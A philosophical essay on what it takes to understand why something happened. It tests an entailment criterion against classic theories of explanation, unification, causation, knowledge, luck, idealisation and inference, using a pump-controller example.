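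The barometer example also shows that requiring the explaining facts to come first isn't enough. The barometer drops before the storm, so it meets the requirement even though its drop doesn't explain the storm. The requirement would rule out Lena's case if the light comes on after the pump stops, and it would rule out explaining an eclipse by where the sun, moon and earth were a week later.

Bromberger suggested a subtler repair, on which we ask "why?" when something departs from a rule we would expect to hold, and a good answer completes the rule with an "unless". For example, the pump keeps running unless the tank is full and the valve is closed. This fits how people ask about known facts, and it handles some of the backward cases. We can calculate the length of a pendulum from the time it takes to swing, but "no pendulum has this length unless it swings in this time" is false, because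 a pendulum of the same length might be hanging still. The repair doesn't handle Lena's case, though, because if the light never fails, it is true that the pump keeps running unless the light is on.

Other counterexamples contain something irrelevant. Someone waves a wand over table salt, and the salt dissolves when it goes into water. All salt treated in this way dissolves in water, so the deductive model lets us explain the dissolving by the spell. It might seem that DR-Arg's requirement of minimal premises would help. But suppose the stop happened on a Tuesday (d), and consider the premises

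{f, v, d, f∧v∧d→s}

The premises are all true and they entail s. If we remove d, they no longer do, so the argument is minimal, and it presents Tuesday as one of the reasons the pump stopped. Minimality removes premises that the derivation doesn't need, but here the irrelevant condition is part of the rule itself. We could insist on the stronger rule f∧v→s instead, and Salmon notes that several technical devices can block irrelevance in deductive explanations. This problem doesn't affect Lena, because her premises contain nothing superfluous.

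### Does an explanation have to entail the outcome?

These cases suggest that entailment is not sufficient for understanding why. Michael Scriven's example of paresis suggests that it may not be necessary either. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only people whose syphilis went untreated through its earlier stages can get it. If a patient has paresis, untreated syphilis explains why. But only about 25% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so if we knew only that a patient had untreated syphilis, we should predict that he would not get it.

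For a pump version, suppose a worn relay cuts off the motor on about one start in four, and a sound relay never does. An engineer finds that the relay is worn and that everything else is in order. She seems to have learned why the pump stopped. But without the observation that it stopped, her beliefs don't entail s, and they make ¬s more likely than s.

A defender of entailment could reply that the engineer's explanation is incomplete. Perhaps heat or vibration determines which starts fail, and the full explanation would entail s. Hempel and Oppenheim similarly thought it incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. The reply is plausible for a relay, but much less so for radioactive decay, where physicists usually assume that there is no hidden factor. Even in the relay case, the engineer understands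 more than she did before she opened the panel, and a yes-or-no criterion cannot reflect that improvement.

Hempel's own extension to probable outcomes doesn't cover this case, because it requires the explanatory statements to make the outcome *highly* probable. We could instead explain the pump's chance of stopping. The engineer's beliefs entail that this chance was one in four, so the deductive model can explain it. That would be a respectable answer in physics, where some philosophers think quantum theory explains only the probabilities, but it doesn't answer the operator's question of why the pump stopped this morning.

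Wesley Salmon dropped the requirement of high probability. In his 1971 theory, an explanation lists the factors that make a difference to the probability of the outcome, whether they raise it or lower it. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to about 25%, so it belongs in the explanation. Oddly, the same facts about the relay would then explain what the pump did whether it stopped or kept running. Salmon accepted this because he thought that when a process is truly random, we understand its unlikely results as well as its likely ones. It was still hard to tell causes from effects using his theory, because different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of probabilities, and he later gave up trying to define explanation by probabilities alone.

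Requiring entailment causes few problems for a controller that follows fixed rules. But I think the case of paresis is good evidence that, when chance plays a part, people can understand why something happened even though what they know would not have led them to expect it.

### Fitting the fact in with everything else

Michael Friedman thought the deductive model gave the wrong account of understanding. As Newman puts it in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (2012), deductive explanations may give us a reason to expect something without helping us understand it. In 1974 Friedman proposed that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate things we simply have to accept. For example, people had to accept Galileo's law of falling bodies as a separate fact until they could derive it from Newton's laws, which also cover the planets.

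To turn this into a definition, we have to count what we accept, which is hard to do in logic. Two laws L₁ and L₂ follow from the single sentence L₁∧L₂. Deriving them from it seems to reduce two things we accept to one, but it explains nothing. Knowledge bases have the same problem, because {f, v} and {f∧v} have the same consequences, although the first contains two formulas and the second contains one.

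Friedman tried to count only sentences that we could have grounds to accept independently of one another. Philip Kitcher found a flaw in this. Suppose a theory has two axioms, and we could accept either without the other. Both axioms are among the theory's consequences, so the smallest set that covers those consequences already has two members. Adding the theory doesn't reduce that number, so by Friedman's definition the theory unifies nothing, however much follows from it.

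Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. Roughly, the best explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and most specific patterns. He used this to answer the flagpole problem. We already explain the sizes of mountains, stars and flagpoles by how they came into being and what happened to them later. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with the second would lose many conclusions, because many objects don't cast a suitable shadow.

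This is ingenious, but it only works if there are fewer suitable shadows than objects. Eric Barnes objected that Newton's mechanics works equally well forwards and backwards in time. We can derive the planets' positions next year from their positions and velocities today, and their positions today from their positions and velocities next year, using the same laws and the same kinds of premises. Neither derivation unifies more than the other, yet most people would say that only the first is an explanation.

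A small calculation shows how the same thing can happen with the pump. Suppose that only a full tank and a closed valve stop it, and that the light is on exactly when it has stopped. Each morning, Ruth and Lena have four facts to account for: the states of the tank, valve, pump and light. Ruth accepts the states of the tank and valve and derives the other two. Lena accepts the state of the light first, then accepts another reading only when she can't derive it.

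| Tank | Valve | Facts Ruth has to accept | Facts Lena has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | closed | 2 | 1 |
| full | open | 2 | 2 |
| not full | closed | 2 | 2 |
| not full | open | 2 | 3 |

Lena's method is more economical if the cases in the top row happen more often than those in the bottom row. That depends on how people use the tank, not on whether the light explains why the pump stopped. Friedman counted laws and Kitcher counted patterns, so neither would count in quite this way, but any method based only on what follows from what risks the same result.

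Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert applied the idea of unification to a single person's beliefs, which makes their theory the closest of these to the entailment criterion. Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, describes it as a system of costs and gains. The person's beliefs are either basic or derived from basic ones. Adding a hypothesis to her basic beliefs counts as a cost, adding an observation does not, and deriving an observation counts as a gain. An explanation gives her understanding if it leaves her beliefs more unified overall.

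Suppose a new law subtracts 5 points from her score and each observation she derives adds 1 (these numbers are only for illustration). Inventing a law to explain one stop lowers her score by 4, but if the same law explains ten stops, her score rises by 5. Schurz and Lambert exclude the explanation that everything happens because God wants it to in this way. It needs a new guess about God's wishes for every event, and each guess subtracts more points than deriving the event adds.

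The system handles our observers' cases fairly well. Ruth already accepts the two readings and the rule, so deriving s from them makes her beliefs more unified with no offsetting loss. Tim derives nothing from a law and gains no unification. If Hugo merely guessed that the motor was hot in order to explain one stop, his beliefs become less unified. But if he got the idea from a faulty thermometer, he may count it as an observation, which carries no loss, and his false belief then makes his beliefs more unified. Schurz and Lambert need the truth condition to exclude him, and they can use it because their own condition supplements theories such as Hempel's rather than replacing them.

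Lena gets only part of the gain, because Schurz and Lambert give less credit to an argument that predicts an observation without citing its causes. One of their reasons is that knowing the causes gives us practical control. Ruth can restart the pump by opening the valve, but Lena would achieve nothing by unscrewing the bulb. This seems right to me, but it means Schurz and Lambert reach the correct verdict on Lena by appealing to causes rather than to unification itself.

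They also noticed that citing a cause isn't always enough to explain an event. Suppose Peter flies past a third-floor window, and someone explains that one second earlier he was flying past the fifth floor. The premises are true, they cite a cause, and together with the laws of nature they entail what happened. But we are just as puzzled as before, because the cause needs explaining as much as the effect. A better explanation would be that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet.

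Victor Gijsbers objected that this can't be right if a belief system is just a set of beliefs. The news about the fire brigade is unsurprising only because we can imagine an explanation for it, such as the brigade choosing our building for its test. But that story would also have explained Peter's flight, so his flight should not have been surprising either. Schurz replied that a belief system contains a list of the arguments a person knows as well as her beliefs. Until someone mentioned the jumping sheet, we had no argument that led from fire brigades to people passing the window. A knowledge base in DR-Arg does not include a list of known arguments.

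Erik Weber and Maarten van Dyck objected that an explanation can be useful even when its premises are as puzzling as what it explains. For example, truckers break the speed limit more often than car drivers, and one reason is that more truckers have radar detectors, though we might then wonder why they do. Schurz prefers the explanation that truckers' pay depends more on the distance they drive, but accepts that the radar detectors have some explanatory value.

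More generally, Schurz doubts that explanation has a strict definition. Good explanations typically let us expect the outcome, give its causes and unify what we know, much as birds typically have wings and fly. But a good explanation occasionally lacks one of these features. If Schurz is right, the entailment criterion takes one typical feature, that explanations let us expect the outcome, and treats its strictest form as the whole of understanding.

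Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, makes a more basic objection to Friedman and Kitcher. Deriving many beliefs from a few doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the few. Finding the most unified version of everything we believe would also take far more computation than people can do, so they can't be doing this when they come to understand something.

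### Derivations that mirror causes

Michael Strevens keeps the deductive argument but requires it to represent a causal process. He says an argument *causally entails* its conclusion when it is the right sort of argument to represent a process that leads to the state of affairs in the conclusion. Ruth's argument follows the same order as the process in the plant, from the tank and the valve, through the rule, to the pump. Lena's argument goes from the light to the pump, the reverse of the process. Tim's and Cora's arguments don't represent any process.

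Hugo's argument represents a process, since hot motors do stop the pump, but not the one that took place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding quotes Strevens as saying that an argument can represent a causal process "whether truly or not". We therefore have to add that the representation is true, which requires more than true premises. Suppose the tank is full, the valve is closed and the rule holds, but the power failed a second before the controller could act. Ruth's premises are still true and still entail s. But the process she has in mind never happened, so she is wrong about why the pump stopped.

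No purely logical condition would draw the same distinction. Suppose Hugo was right that the motor had overheated. His beliefs would be {h, h→s}, and he would understand why the pump stopped. Lena's beliefs are {l, l→s}. The two sets differ only in one letter, and the choice of letter for a sentence doesn't affect entailment, consistency or minimality. Any test that uses only these notions must therefore give the same result for Hugo and Lena.

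This question involves Jaegwon Kim's distinction between explanatory internalism, on which a person who understands grasps relations among her own beliefs, and explanatory externalism, on which she grasps relations in the world. The entailment criterion is an extreme form of internalism because it considers only one relation among beliefs. Minimal premises and unification add further relations among beliefs, and these are enough to separate Ruth from Tim and Cora. But to separate her from Hugo, we have to know the temperature of the motor, and to separate her from Lena, we have to know whether the light controls the pump or the pump controls the light.

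Kitcher held that our judgments about what causes what come from our efforts to unify our beliefs, so he would not agree that we have to look outside our beliefs for causes. If he were right, Lena's mistake would show up once we looked at enough of what she and everyone else believed. But the planets are a serious problem for this view, because in that case we can look at the whole system and still not find the direction.

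On Strevens's view, which lies between the two, a person grasps how the effect follows from the cause by grasping how the conclusion follows from the premises. John Greco's distinction between the vehicle and the object of understanding helps clarify this. When we use a map to understand Manhattan, the map is the vehicle and Manhattan is the object. A knowledge base can be a vehicle in the same sense. By checking that KB_E entails s, we learn that the knowledge base connects its premises to s, but not that a corresponding connection exists in the world.

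Engineers could restore some of the missing information. Model reconciliation began with planning models, which list what each action requires and what it does, and so record the direction of causation. Translating these models into ordinary formulas turns both requirements and effects into conditionals, and entailment treats all conditionals alike. A controller that recorded which conditionals run from cause to effect could avoid giving the warning light as a reason. The record would still have to be correct, and the controller would still have to check whether the power had failed first.

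## Is understanding more than knowing the right facts?

If we can't use entailment to distinguish a reason from a sign, we can add the reason to the knowledge base. Let b stand for "the pump stopped because the tank was full and the valve was closed". The improved criterion requires KB_E to entail both s and b. More generally, a person understands why φ when her beliefs entail both φ and "φ because ψ", where ψ is the actual reason.

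We need a new atom because the connectives can't express "because". In the earlier power failure case, for example, f, v and s are all true, but b is false. We can at least add b→f, b→v and b→s to everyone's beliefs, since b can't be true unless its parts are true.

The change gives better results for the people in the control room. Ruth thinks the pump stopped because of the tank and the valve, so she believes b. Tim and Lena have no view about why it stopped. Hugo falsely believes it stopped because the motor overheated. Cora's contradictory beliefs still entail b, so we still need to require consistency.

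The new criterion also excludes people who have true premises but identify the wrong cause, as in the power failure. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), Grimm imagines someone who finds the refrigerator warm, sees that it is unplugged, and concludes that it stopped because it had no power. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and someone may have pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire.

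### Understanding why as knowing why

Many philosophers would also replace "believes" with "knows". On their view, understanding why the pump stopped is just knowing why it stopped. Similarly, a cook understands why her eyes are watering if she knows that it is because she is chopping onions. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces this view to Aristotle and calls it the dominant one in the philosophy of science. Kareem Khalifa identifies understanding with knowing a correct explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that if we have good theories of explanation and knowledge, we don't need a separate theory of understanding.

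To count as knowledge, a belief has to be true, and the person needs good grounds for it and can't be right merely by luck. Suppose a tank's level gauge has jammed at "full" and an operator trusts it. If the tank happens to be full, her belief is true and well grounded, but most philosophers would deny that she *knows* the tank is full. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 examples convinced most of them that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. A knowledge base contains the same f whether she read a working gauge, read a jammed one or guessed.

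Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends a strong version of the view, on which a person understands why something happened if and only if she knows why it happened. One argument is that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why a drug works but doesn't know why it works. "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" also sounds contradictory, but it could be true, and it stops sounding odd after an "if". "If it's raining and I don't know it, there is something I don't know" makes sense. The sentence about Jane still sounds wrong after an "if", so Sliwa concludes that the problem is in its meaning.

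This is decent evidence that understanding requires knowledge. Hannon reports that even Alison Hills, who thinks a person can have one without the other, agrees that such sentences sound wrong. The other half of Sliwa's claim, that knowing why is enough for understanding why, has less support from ordinary speech, because "John knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why" sounds fine.

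### The child and the fire

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines that his house has burned down because of faulty wiring. His young son asks why, and Pritchard tells him. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could cause a fire. He does seem to know that it caused this one, since his father is a reliable source. But Pritchard thinks the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down.

The boy meets the improved criterion because his knowledge base contains, and therefore entails, "the house burned down because of faulty wiring". Tim could meet it just as easily if his colleague told him that the pump had stopped because the tank was full and the valve was closed. Requiring knowledge instead of belief doesn't exclude the boy either, because he has a good source.

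Adults are often in the same position. *Types of understanding* (Baumberger, 2011) gives the example of someone who learns from a climate scientist that the world has warmed mainly because of greenhouse gases but has no idea how such gases could warm anything.

Sliwa replies that the father and the boy don't know the same things, and that the boy understands less because he knows less. The father already knew that frayed cables can throw sparks, that heaters can set fire to curtains, and that people commit arson for the insurance money. When he learns that the wiring was at fault, he can rule out a heater, a candle, a cigarette and arson. The boy may distinguish only between someone lighting the fire on purpose and the house catching fire by itself, so he can rule out much less when he learns the same thing.

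If the boy has no idea what wiring is, Sliwa denies that he knows it caused the fire. He knows only that the sentence his father spoke is true. This would also explain why we can describe John as knowing without understanding.

Sliwa's reply is persuasive about the boy, but the improved criterion still fails. It tests only whether a person's knowledge base entails the because-claim, and both the father's and the boy's do. Adding formulas for the father's extra knowledge, such as "if the wiring caused the fire, the heater didn't", would make his knowledge base entail more than the boy's, but both would still meet the criterion. The criterion also can't distinguish a boy who knows a little about wiring from one who knows only that a sentence is true, because propositional logic represents the whole because-claim as a single letter.

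### Does the list of missing facts end?

We could add the missing facts to the criterion. The boy would then have to believe that faulty wiring can make a cable overheat, and that a hot cable can set fire to the wood beside it. But his father can tell him these things too, and he can believe them in the same way he believed the first.

Grimm gives the example of his 1991 Volkswagen. All the dashboard gauges go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but he can't see how a bad switch would make the gauges fail. Similarly, a student can accept on her teacher's word that a mathematical proof works because one element is divisible by another, and still not see why that matters. The teacher can explain that step too, and the student can accept the explanation on trust. Grimm thinks this could go on indefinitely without the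 student ever seeing how the theorem depends on the proof. He still counts understanding as a kind of knowledge, but one that requires a richer sort of belief than mere assent.

It also isn't obvious how much of a mechanism someone must know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradford Skow holds that someone who knows only that a piece of litmus paper was dipped in acid doesn't understand why it turned red. She also needs to know how the acid turned it red. But by that standard, the cook doesn't understand why her eyes are watering unless she knows some chemistry. A chemist could ask her for more detail, and if we always required more, hardly anyone would understand why anything happens.

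On Sliwa's view, each additional fact improves a person's understanding and no particular fact creates it, so the list doesn't need to end. This seems the best way to stop the regress of mechanisms, but it doesn't answer Grimm. The student who takes every step on trust keeps acquiring facts, but her understanding of the proof probably doesn't improve at the same rate.

### Closeness to complete knowledge

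Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, first describes perfect understanding and then measures how far people fall short of it, whereas most philosophers look for the least a person needs in order to understand something. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, follow Kelp's strategy.

It might seem that someone who knows everything about a phenomenon understands it perfectly. Kelp's example shows why this isn't quite right. A drop of some substance turns a piece of blue litmus paper red, and a person knows four facts about it:

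1. The drop made the paper turn red.
2. Acids, and only acids, turn blue litmus paper red.
3. The drop was acidic.
4. The drop made the paper turn red because it was acidic.

However, she heard each fact from a different person and hasn't put them together. Kelp thinks she understands little or nothing about what happened, and that more facts wouldn't help if she collected them in the same way. Her knowledge needs to be well connected, meaning that she bases her beliefs on one another in a way that reflects which facts support and explain which others. For example, she should believe fact 3 because it follows from facts 1 and 2.

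Perfect understanding is therefore complete and maximally well-connected knowledge, and the closer a person comes to it, the better she understands. How close she has to come to count as understanding something depends on the context. In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (2017), Kelp gives the example of an eight-year-old who understands human evolution by the standards of a primary school but not by those of a committee hiring a biology professor.

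Like the similarity score Σ, this measures distance from a complete set, but the two can give quite different results. Suppose the controller's knowledge base is {f, v, f∧v→s}, and every belief in the table counts as knowledge.

| First operator | Second operator | Σ (first, second) | Who understands better, on Kelp's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, v | f∧v→s | 0.80, 0.25 | no definite answer |
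| f, v, f∧v→s, not connected | the same, connected | 1, 1 | the second |
| f, v, f∧v→s | the same, plus "the motor is not hot" | 1, 0.86 | the second |

In the top row, one operator knows the readings and the other knows the rule. Σ ranks any two people, but Kelp admits having no general method for ranking them. Kelp's one exact principle is that a person who has all of another's beliefs and connections, and knows more, understands better. This doesn't cover two people who each know something the other doesn't.

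In the middle row, the two knowledge bases are the same set of formulas, so no score that compares sets could separate the operators.

The bottom row comes from Kelp's disagreement with Khalifa, who treats knowledge of a good and correct explanation as the ideal of understanding. In Kelp's example, a student learns that a falling object's acceleration depends on the net forces acting on it. Later she hears a rival explanation, credited to Aristotle, that it depends on the object's mass, and she can't tell which is right. Then she learns of Galileo's thought experiment, which rules out the rival. If heavier objects fell faster, a light object tied to a heavy one would slow it down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy object alone, because together they are heavier. The student now understands better than she did at first, although the correct explanation she knows hasn't changed.

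Khalifa argued that knowing an explanation already requires being able to reject its rivals. Kelp answers that people often learn an explanation from someone they trust and have no reply when an equally trustworthy person offers a different one. This seems right, and it raises a difficulty for Σ. An operator who checks the motor to rule out Hugo's theory learns something the controller has no record of, so her score falls.

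Σ also measures closeness to the explainer, while Kelp measures closeness to the truth. If the level sensor has jammed and the tank is half empty, an operator who shares the controller's mistake scores 1, while one who has looked into the tank and replaced f with ¬f scores 0.53. Those scores may be reasonable as a measure of how well an operator can follow the controller's reasoning, but not of how well she understands the tank.

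### Coherence among beliefs

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks the connections between beliefs matter most. In a 2003 book, he argued that once a person's beliefs are true, the rest of understanding takes place in her own mind. She has to grasp how the beliefs cohere, meaning how they support and explain one another. Beliefs can be consistent without cohering. For example, "the tank is full" and "today is Tuesday" are consistent, but neither supports or explains the other.

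Kvanvig and Kelp agree about the person with the litmus paper, who hasn't connected what she knows. They disagree about whether understanding requires the beliefs to be knowledge. Kelp argues that it does by comparing a biologist with a sect leader. The biologist studies a phenomenon carefully and arrives at a theory that explains the data. The sect leader makes up both theory and data to suit his own interests, and comes to believe them. By coincidence, his beliefs are identical to the biologist's and all true.

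The two sets of beliefs are equally coherent and equally informative, so on Kvanvig's account the two men understand the phenomenon equally well. Kelp allows that they understand the *theory* equally well but thinks the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because the sect leader's beliefs have no connection to it. The entailment criterion and Σ give the same result as Kvanvig's account here, since they depend only on what the beliefs are.

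### Right by luck

Kvanvig's example is a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything she believes about them is true, and she can answer any question on the subject. But most other books about the Comanche are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig thinks this luck keeps her from knowing these things, but that she still understands them. In a later version, the book itself is wrong, and the reader, who is dyslexic, happens to misread every error as a truth.

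Grimm distinguishes two kinds of luck. The reader's book may be unreliable but happen to be right, or she may have chosen a reliable book by chance. Pritchard makes a similar distinction, and the three disagree as follows.

| Her book | The other books | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | knows and understands | knows and understands | knows and understands |
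| reliable | unreliable | only understands | only understands | both or neither, depending on the details |
| unreliable but right | either | only understands | neither | neither |

Grimm's strongest cases against Kvanvig are in the bottom row. In one, the CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking over a vase while exactly that is happening in front of him. He has the right cause and effect, but the drug could just as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee. Grimm denies that Albert understands why the vase fell. He also argues that an author who explained the Comanche's success from a single badly chosen example wouldn't understand it, even if the explanation were true, and that the author's readers could hardly understand it any better.

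For the middle row, Grimm borrows an example from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria, and only one book has the right answer. When asked which child knows the capital, people name the one who read "Vienna". But if that child had already read twenty books of lies and believed them all, we would hesitate to say she knows the capital. Grimm thinks we would hesitate just as much to credit a reader of the Comanche book with understanding.

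Sliwa adds that lucky evidence is common. A detective about to charge the wrong man notices a tiny clue only because a spider walks over it. She is lucky to have seen it, but nobody would deny that she then knows who the murderer is.

Baumberger sides with Kvanvig, even about the unreliable book. He compares understanding with knowing how to do something: someone who learned to swim by luck still knows how to swim. But the comparison works only if understanding is mainly an ability, which is part of the dispute. Studies of how people use the word give mixed support for lucky understanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

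Hills raises a related question about ignored evidence. In a case that Hannon discusses, you read about Napoleon's career and correctly work out why he was a great general. Your history teacher, whom you trust, then tells you that he wasn't. The teacher says this only because he dislikes Napoleon, but you don't know that, and you ignore what he says. Hills thinks you still understand why Napoleon was great, though you no longer know why. Hannon doesn't share this intuition and wonders how much we should rely on such intuitions.

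If Kvanvig is right, KB_E needs only true formulas that fit together, whatever their source. If Grimm is right, engineers would also have to record where each formula came from and how reliable that source was. A program might generate plausible reasons for the controller's decisions without using the controller's log, and those reasons might happen to be correct this morning. Whether or not we call the result understanding, an operator who relies on that program will probably be wrong tomorrow, which is a good reason to keep the record that Grimm's view requires.

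### Falsehoods that explain

Knowledge has to be true, but scientists often explain things with statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules are points that don't attract one another. No such gas can exist, but the law explains quite well how real gases behave at high temperatures and low pressures. Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding doesn't always require truth, and Baumberger agrees. If they are right, understanding isn't a kind of knowledge.

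One reply is that physicists accept the ideal gas law without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this idea to Pritchard and adds that a scientist who took the law for a literal description would understand gases less well. Kvanvig similarly says that physicists understand both the model and how it relates to reality. Baumberger answers that climate scientists don't know exactly how their models differ from the climate but still understand a good deal about global warming. This is true, but they do know that the models are simplified and roughly where they can trust them, which may be enough for Kvanvig's point.

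The entailment criterion has trouble with idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space, but a physicist who uses it believes that they take up some. Adding the assumption to her knowledge base would make it inconsistent, and it would then entail everything. We would have to keep what she accepts for the sake of an explanation separate from what she believes. The criterion also doesn't allow for approximation. Suppose the law gives a pressure of 100 units and the true pressure is 99.5. A physicist would call this a success, but her explanation entails the wrong pressure and doesn't entail the right one.

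Ruth's rule is also an idealisation if we read it as a general claim, because a full tank and a closed valve don't stop the pump when the override is on. Requiring every general belief to be strictly true would therefore exclude Ruth as well as Hugo. Michael Strevens holds that idealisations help us understand because they leave out things that make no difference to what we want to explain. We can adapt his view into a test that separates Ruth from Hugo, by correcting the falsehood and checking whether the explanation survives. If we replace Ruth's rule with f∧v∧¬o→s and add that the override is off, her beliefs still entail s. But if we correct Hugo's belief that the motor overheated, he has no explanation left.

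The test is less helpful when a false belief is central to someone's thinking. Copernicus thought the earth moves around the sun in a circle. A seven-year-old may think humans descended from apes, when humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Elgin thinks both have some understanding, and that Copernicus had more than the astronomers before him. Kvanvig allows false beliefs only at the edges of a subject. When the false beliefs are central, he thinks we speak of understanding as a courtesy, as we do when we speak of "the current state of scientific knowledge" while admitting that some of it is probably false.

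Baumberger's response is convincing. When we find out that a claim is false, we stop saying that anyone knew it, but we still say that Copernicus understood something about the planets. A defender of knowledge could reply that Copernicus also knew something weaker and true, that the planets go around the sun, and that this knowledge was his understanding. Baumberger doubts that we can cleanly separate out the false beliefs when much of the theory depends on them.

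If understanding comes in degrees, truth can be one of the factors that vary. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes that a person who is sufficiently committed to a theory understands its subject better the more fully she grasps the theory, the better it fits the facts, and the better justified her commitment is. A single score such as Σ can't show these three factors separately. Kelp's sect leader would have a theory that fits the facts well but a poorly justified commitment to it. The boy whose house burned down has a true explanation and a good reason to believe it, so he must lack grasp of it.

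## What does grasping why add to believing the reasons?

Philosophers usually say that the boy whose house burned down has the right explanation but does not grasp it. Grasping an explanation might involve doing something with it, such as drawing the conclusion from the premises. If so, we cannot capture grasping by adding more formulas to a list. Lewis Carroll showed why with a joke in 1895.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

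In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- **A.** If two things are equal to the same thing, they are equal to each other.
- **B.** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and it challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic alone. The conversation then goes like this:

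1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, "If A and B are true, Z must be true." It does. He tells it that it must now accept Z.
2. The Tortoise points out that he is relying on another conditional, D, "If A, B and C are true, Z must be true." It accepts D as well, and Achilles announces that logic will now take it "by the throat".
3. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as E, "If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true." Until it has accepted E, it sees no need to accept Z.

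Months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. The Tortoise has agreed to everything Achilles has asked, but it still hasn't concluded Z.

Now suppose an operator believes f, v and f∧v→s but hasn't put them together. For her, C is the formula

f∧v∧(f∧v→s)→s

This is true in all eight rows of the truth table, so adding it to KB_E rules nothing out. Every knowledge base entails C, D, E and the rest, so hers already did. Her knowledge base also entailed s, so she met the entailment criterion before Achilles wrote anything down. We could add s itself, but then she would believe it as a bare fact, as Tim does, and not because she had worked it out.

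Computer programs that prove theorems avoid this regress because their inference rules are instructions that the computer carries out, not entries in the knowledge base. Without those instructions, a computer would never derive s from a file containing f, v, the rule and a thousand of Achilles's conditionals. The philosopher Peter Winch made a similar point about people. In a passage quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, he wrote that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

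A defender of the entailment criterion could say that if the Tortoise accepts A, B and "if A and B, then Z" but won't accept Z, perhaps it doesn't understand the word "if". Believing a conditional would then include being ready to use it, and nothing would need to be added to the knowledge base. This is plausible for modus ponens, an inference nearly everyone makes. But roughly four people in ten miss modus tollens, and we don't usually conclude that they don't know what "if" means. Someone can also be ready to take each step in a long proof without having taken them all.

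### What does a person do when she infers?

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet, because she believes that rain makes them wet. For this to be an inference, it isn't enough that her first two beliefs cause the third. A habitually depressed man's thought "I am having so much fun" might regularly cause him to think about how much suffering there is in the world, but he wouldn't be inferring the second thought from the first.

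Boghossian's explanation, adapted from Frege, is that the man doesn't take the first thought to support the second. To infer, a person has to take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Boghossian calls this requirement the Taking Condition.

The condition explains why it seems impossible to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic. Both the axioms and the theorem are true, so the step wouldn't lead anyone to a false belief. But an ordinary person can't see that the axioms support the theorem without a proof.

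It is hard to say what "taking" is, though. The obvious answer is that the operator believes her premises support her conclusion, but Boghossian worries that this asks too much of children. A boy playing hide-and-seek can work out from a bicycle left against a tree that his friend is hiding somewhere else, but he may have no concept of one claim supporting another.

The answer also risks restarting Carroll's regress, as Blake-Turner (2020) shows in detail in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*. Suppose the operator infers s from f, v and the rule, and that doing so requires a prior belief, T₁, that these three premises support s. If T₁ is another premise, she is inferring s from four premises and needs a further belief, T₂, that those four support s, and so on.

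Treating T₁ as a background belief instead of a premise would make our explanation circular. The difference between the two is that she bases her conclusion only on the premise, and basing is what we were trying to explain.

Boghossian prefers to say that someone who infers is following a rule, such as modus ponens. This leads to a second regress. Suppose someone has a rule of answering at once any email that needs an answer. To follow it, she seems to have to infer, from the fact that this email needs an answer, that the rule requires her to answer it now. If inferring requires following a rule, and following a rule requires inferring, nobody could start doing either. Boghossian responds by accepting that people follow rules and giving up on analysing how they do it.

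Blake-Turner objects that this explains inference by something at least as mysterious, and that we still don't know where the taking comes from. He also doubts that adding one more mental cause to the premises could turn mere causation into reasoning. He proposes that when the operator draws her conclusion, she thereby represents the premises as supporting it and commits herself to that, so the taking doesn't come before the inference.

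Wright (2012) thinks we should drop the taking condition, and *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that a person can infer without representing her premises as supporting anything. Boghossian himself says elsewhere that quick, effortless inferences, like the one about the rain, seem to involve no taking state. That is a substantial concession, since most everyday inferences are quick.

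The dispute makes little difference to the entailment criterion. On all these views, inferring takes more than having the premises, and we can't supply what's missing by adding a formula to KB_E. An engineer could instead keep a separate list of the inferences the operator has actually made, like the list of known arguments that Schurz includes in a belief system. This would be an improvement, but the list would then determine whether the operator understands, which ⊨ was supposed to do.

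Inferring a conclusion is also not enough for understanding why it is true. Lena meets the Taking Condition when she infers from the warning light that the pump has stopped, but she doesn't know why it stopped. To understand why, a person has to see her premises as *explaining* the conclusion.

### Grasp as recognition

Michael Strevens, who requires explanatory arguments to represent causal processes, agrees that having a correct explanation isn't enough for understanding. He first uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever connects a person's mind to the explanatory facts so that she understands. He then proposes that, roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognize instances of it.

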